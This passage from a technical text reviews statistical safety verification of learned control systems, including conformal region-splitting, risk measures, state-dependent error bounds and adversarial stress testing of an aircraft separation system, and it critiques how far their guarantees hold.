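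P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′).

Here a is a possible piece of advice, pᵢ is the probability of the aircraft's i-th response to it, and the inner maximum is over all cells c′ that this response can lead to. Suppose the network may advise either climbing or staying level. Climbing leads to cells with a bound of at most 1% with probability 0.8, and to cells with a bound of at most 10% with probability 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If staying level gives 5%, the cell's bound is 5%, the larger of the two.

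The probability of a near miss was below 6.05% from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores for only four continuous variables, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The bound depends on the assumption that the other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all with equal probability, so it doesn't cover a pilot who deliberately steers into the first aircraft's path.

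### Splitting the starting conditions into regions

Fan and colleagues give a separate verdict for each region of a simulator's parameters. In most of their tests, the procedure was:

1. Simulate 100 runs with parameters drawn from the region.
2. Fit a surrogate for the safety margin to half of the runs, and use the other half to calibrate an error threshold q for ε = 5%.
3. Use an optimiser to find the lowest and highest margins that the surrogate predicts anywhere in the region.
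4. Call the region safe if the lowest prediction minus q is above zero, unsafe if the highest prediction plus q is below zero, and unknown otherwise.
5. Split every unknown region and repeat the procedure for each piece, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

Suppose the predicted margins in a region range from 0.4 to 1.2 m. With q = 0.3 m, the region is safe. With q = 0.5 m, the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.7 m and the region is unknown. Splitting the region helps because predictions vary less within a smaller region and the surrogate is usually more accurate there.

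The simplest split halves the range of a randomly chosen variable. Fan and colleagues also tried using a Gaussian process as the surrogate and splitting at the point where it is least certain, which becomes a shared corner of the new regions. Each such split creates four regions for two variables and 32 for five, and would create about 10¹⁸ for the 60 starting variables of the ten drones.

They compared the methods on the car in a valley that Julian and Kochenderfer also studied, varying its starting position and speed. Halving used 457 regions and the Gaussian process used 364, which saves about a fifth of the simulations. A third method, which splits where the predicted margin minus its uncertainty is close to zero, used 481. All three methods marked between 88.72% and 89.23% of the starting conditions as safe.

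The main results with the Gaussian process were:

| Case | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown | Runs per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 88.72% | 11.28% | 0% | 100 |
| Lane keeping, car settles in its lane | 77.23% | 21.97% | 0.80% | 100 |
| F-16, level flight | 67.18% | 32.81% | 0% | 100 |
| F-16, pulling up | 43.52% | 56.09% | 0.40% | 100 |
| F-16, ground collision avoidance | 3.91% | 96.09% | 0% | 100 |
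| Blood sugar control, five meals a day | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

In the F-16 tests, Fan and colleagues marked an undecided region of minimum size as unsafe if they found even one failing run in it, so the 3.91% figure doesn't mean that the autopilot fails to prevent a crash from 96% of starting conditions. They also report that the F-16 map matched a dense grid of simulations less well than the other maps did. Safe and unsafe starting conditions alternate in a complicated pattern, which a surrogate fitted to so few runs can't reproduce.

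The blood sugar result is wrong in the more dangerous direction, because the procedure marked every starting condition as safe when denser sampling found 6.6% of them unsafe. Each region had only ten runs, with five used for calibration, but a finite threshold for ε = 5% needs at least 19 calibration runs. The "safe" verdict was therefore not supported by a valid 95% interval. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, only an infinite interval provides the guarantee that Fan and colleagues argue their method can give with any number of samples.

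### Comparison with risk-aware verification

Qin and colleagues later compared the conformal verdicts with two risk measures calculated directly from the sampled margins. Value-at-risk at the 95% level is the margin that 95% of runs reach or exceed. Conditional value-at-risk is the average margin over the worst 5% of runs, so it also reflects how bad the failures are. If 97% of runs have a margin of 0.5 m and 3% have a margin of −1 m, value-at-risk is 0.5 m and conditional value-at-risk is −0.4 m. The team is unsafe by the second measure, although it fails in fewer than 5% of runs.

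The methods often disagreed when there were few runs per region. In one set of tests with 50 runs per region, value-at-risk contradicted 26 of 94 conformal verdicts. With 100 runs, it contradicted none of 2,350. With 100 or more runs, neither risk measure disagreed with the conformal verdicts in more than 2.5% of regions in any test. The value-at-risk results are more reliable because Qin and colleagues' formula for estimating the other measure integrates over the better 95% of runs instead of the worst 5%.

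Agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that their verdicts are right, since both can miss the same rare failure. The value-at-risk estimate also does not account for sampling error. The 95th smallest of 100 sampled losses is below the true 95% quantile about 62% of the time.

### Lucky regions

With 50 calibration runs and ε = 5%, the threshold q is the second-largest error. It is too low if at most one of the 50 runs has an error among the largest 5%, which happens with probability

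0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ = 28%.

About 100 of the valley car's 364 regions probably had intervals with less than 95% coverage. These regions aren't necessarily unsafe, because a run with a large error may still have a positive margin. A threshold that happens to be too low is a more serious problem because it makes a "safe" verdict more likely.

Both versions of the work state that a run from the union of all regions marked safe is safe with probability at least 95%. The argument is that if this holds in each region, it also holds for any mixture of them. But the conformal guarantee for a region is an average over all calibration sets, including those that give a large threshold and leave the region unknown. The guarantee doesn't have to hold among only the calibration sets that lead to a "safe" verdict.

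Suppose gusts make 10% of runs unsafe in each of 100 regions. The surrogate predicts a margin of 0.5 m everywhere, and its error is close to zero in calm runs and 1 m in gusty ones. A region passes if at most one of its 50 calibration runs is gusty. The probability of this is 3.4%, so three or four regions pass on average, and 10% of the runs in them are unsafe, which is twice the 5% limit. The conformal guarantee still holds, because in nearly all the other calibrations the threshold is 1 m, which covers every run.

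Splitting gives bad regions more chances to pass. Suppose the risk is 10% everywhere, and engineers test the whole region and then split the failing pieces up to six times, with new runs each time. Each starting condition then gets up to seven chances to be marked safe, and about 21% of them are.

The published guarantee for the union therefore doesn't hold after the selection. For regions fixed in advance, the conformal guarantee limits the probability that both a region is marked safe and a new run from it is unsafe to at most 5%. So if regions with a share s of all runs pass, up to 5%/s of the runs in them may be unsafe. For the valley car, with s = 88.72%, this limit is 5.6%, and splitting raises it. For the F-16's collision avoidance, with s = 3.91%, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The valley car's map is probably still close to the truth, since it agreed well with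 a dense grid of simulations.

Engineers can fix the claim about the union with 59 new runs. They freeze the map, draw the runs from all the safe regions together, and check that every run is safe. If so, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs from the union are unsafe, however they selected the regions. But this bound is an average over the union, so more than 5% of the runs from a single region could still be unsafe.

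Calibrating each region at a stricter confidence level can cover every region marked safe. With the largest error as the threshold, dividing a total α of 5% equally among 364 regions takes 174 calibration runs per region instead of 50. If the number of regions isn't known beforehand, the j-th region tested can get a share of α/(j(j + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than α. The first region then needs 72 calibration runs and the 364th needs 289. With 95% confidence, all the thresholds are valid at once, so they remain valid for whichever regions are selected.

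*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) studies a less strict correction for intervals reported only for selected cases. The correction limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. That could suit a map used to explore a design, but engineers certifying a system would usually want every safe region to be valid.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

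Dividing the state space into regions can also tighten an average guarantee. Geng and colleagues (2025) do this by giving each region its own bound on the perception error.

The score for a region is the largest error in the part of a run that passes through it. If the bound in region i fails with probability at most εᵢ, the union bound implies that the bounds in all M regions hold for a whole run with probability at least 1 − (ε₁ + … + ε_M). Dividing a total failure probability of 5% equally among seven regions allows each bound to fail in 0.71% of runs, so at least 139 calibration runs must pass through each region.

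A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. It gives more weight to regions that runs visit often and to errors early in a run, because they have more time to grow. It can also divide the total failure probability unequally between regions. Unlike Fan and colleagues, Geng and colleagues use one set of runs to choose the regions and another to calibrate them, which keeps the bounds valid.

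They compared this with Cleaveland and colleagues' method, which varies the bound by time step instead of by state:

| | Valley car, by state | Valley car, by time | Racing car, by state | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Runs with all errors within bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time | 256 h | 48 h | 213 h | 196 h |

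For the valley car, which estimated its position from blurred images, the sets were 21% smaller but took about five times as long to compute. Using too few regions made the sets larger, with a total size of over 9 when there were only two regions. For the racing car, a one-tenth-scale model that uses laser distance measurements, the sets shrank by only 0.5%, and the guaranteed distance from the walls increased from about 20 to 21 cm.

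The long computing times come partly from branching. When a reachable set overlaps several regions, the program has to follow each case separately. The racing car's controller adds more branches because it always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues therefore merge similar branches. A limit of 100 branches per step gave the same guaranteed distance from the wall as a limit of 500, and took 109 hours instead of 336. With a limit of 25, the guaranteed distance fell to 9 cm.

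The error bound for each region is calibrated only on runs that enter that region, so the bound holds on average for those runs. The final safety claim is still an average over random starting states, so a particular starting state may lead to a large error every time.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Adaptive stress testing searches directly for the worst conditions. A program controls part of the environment, observes which choices bring the system close to failure, and learns to make those choices more often. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei applied this method to a learned system that advises aircraft when to speed up or slow down.

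In the simulation, 30 aircraft fly along two routes that cross. Some are adversaries, controlled by a neural network that decides every 12 seconds whether to accelerate, slow down or keep the same speed. The network gets the full reward when another aircraft is within three nautical miles, and a smaller reward when the distance is between three and ten. A second method keeps all the aircraft under the tested system's control and searches for dangerous speed limits. A third combines the two.

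| What the search controls | Aircraft in conflict, learned search | Aircraft in conflict, random choices |
|---|---|---|
| One adversary | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| Two adversaries | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| Five adversaries | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed and one, two or five adversaries | 7.00 | 4.80 |

The figures for adversaries alone are averages over 200 simulations. The other figures are the highest averages found at any setting, so chance probably makes them overstate the danger a little, just as it makes regions selected for their good results look safer than they are.

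Two trained adversaries caused nearly twice as many conflicts as two random ones. With five of each, the totals were almost equal, but the trained adversaries had fewer conflicts with each other and more with the aircraft under test. Adversaries also caused conflicts they weren't part of, which a test of one aircraft at a time would miss. With two trained adversaries, 0.34 aircraft per simulation had a conflict in which the tested system controlled both aircraft, compared with 0.21 with random ones.

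None of these numbers is a probability of failure in normal traffic, because the adversaries don't behave like aircraft drawn from D. Engineers could correct for this with importance sampling only if they knew how likely each sequence of adversarial manoeuvres is in reality. As with any falsification method, a search that found no failures wouldn't give a bound either.

The search is more useful for deciding which regions to test. If it finds that two slow aircraft near the crossing cause conflicts, engineers can add that situation to their list of regions, and Guo and colleagues' results can help them repair the system. They can also freeze the trained adversary, treat it as part of the environment and run the zero-failure test against it, but a new adversary trained against the repaired system may succeed more often than the frozen one.
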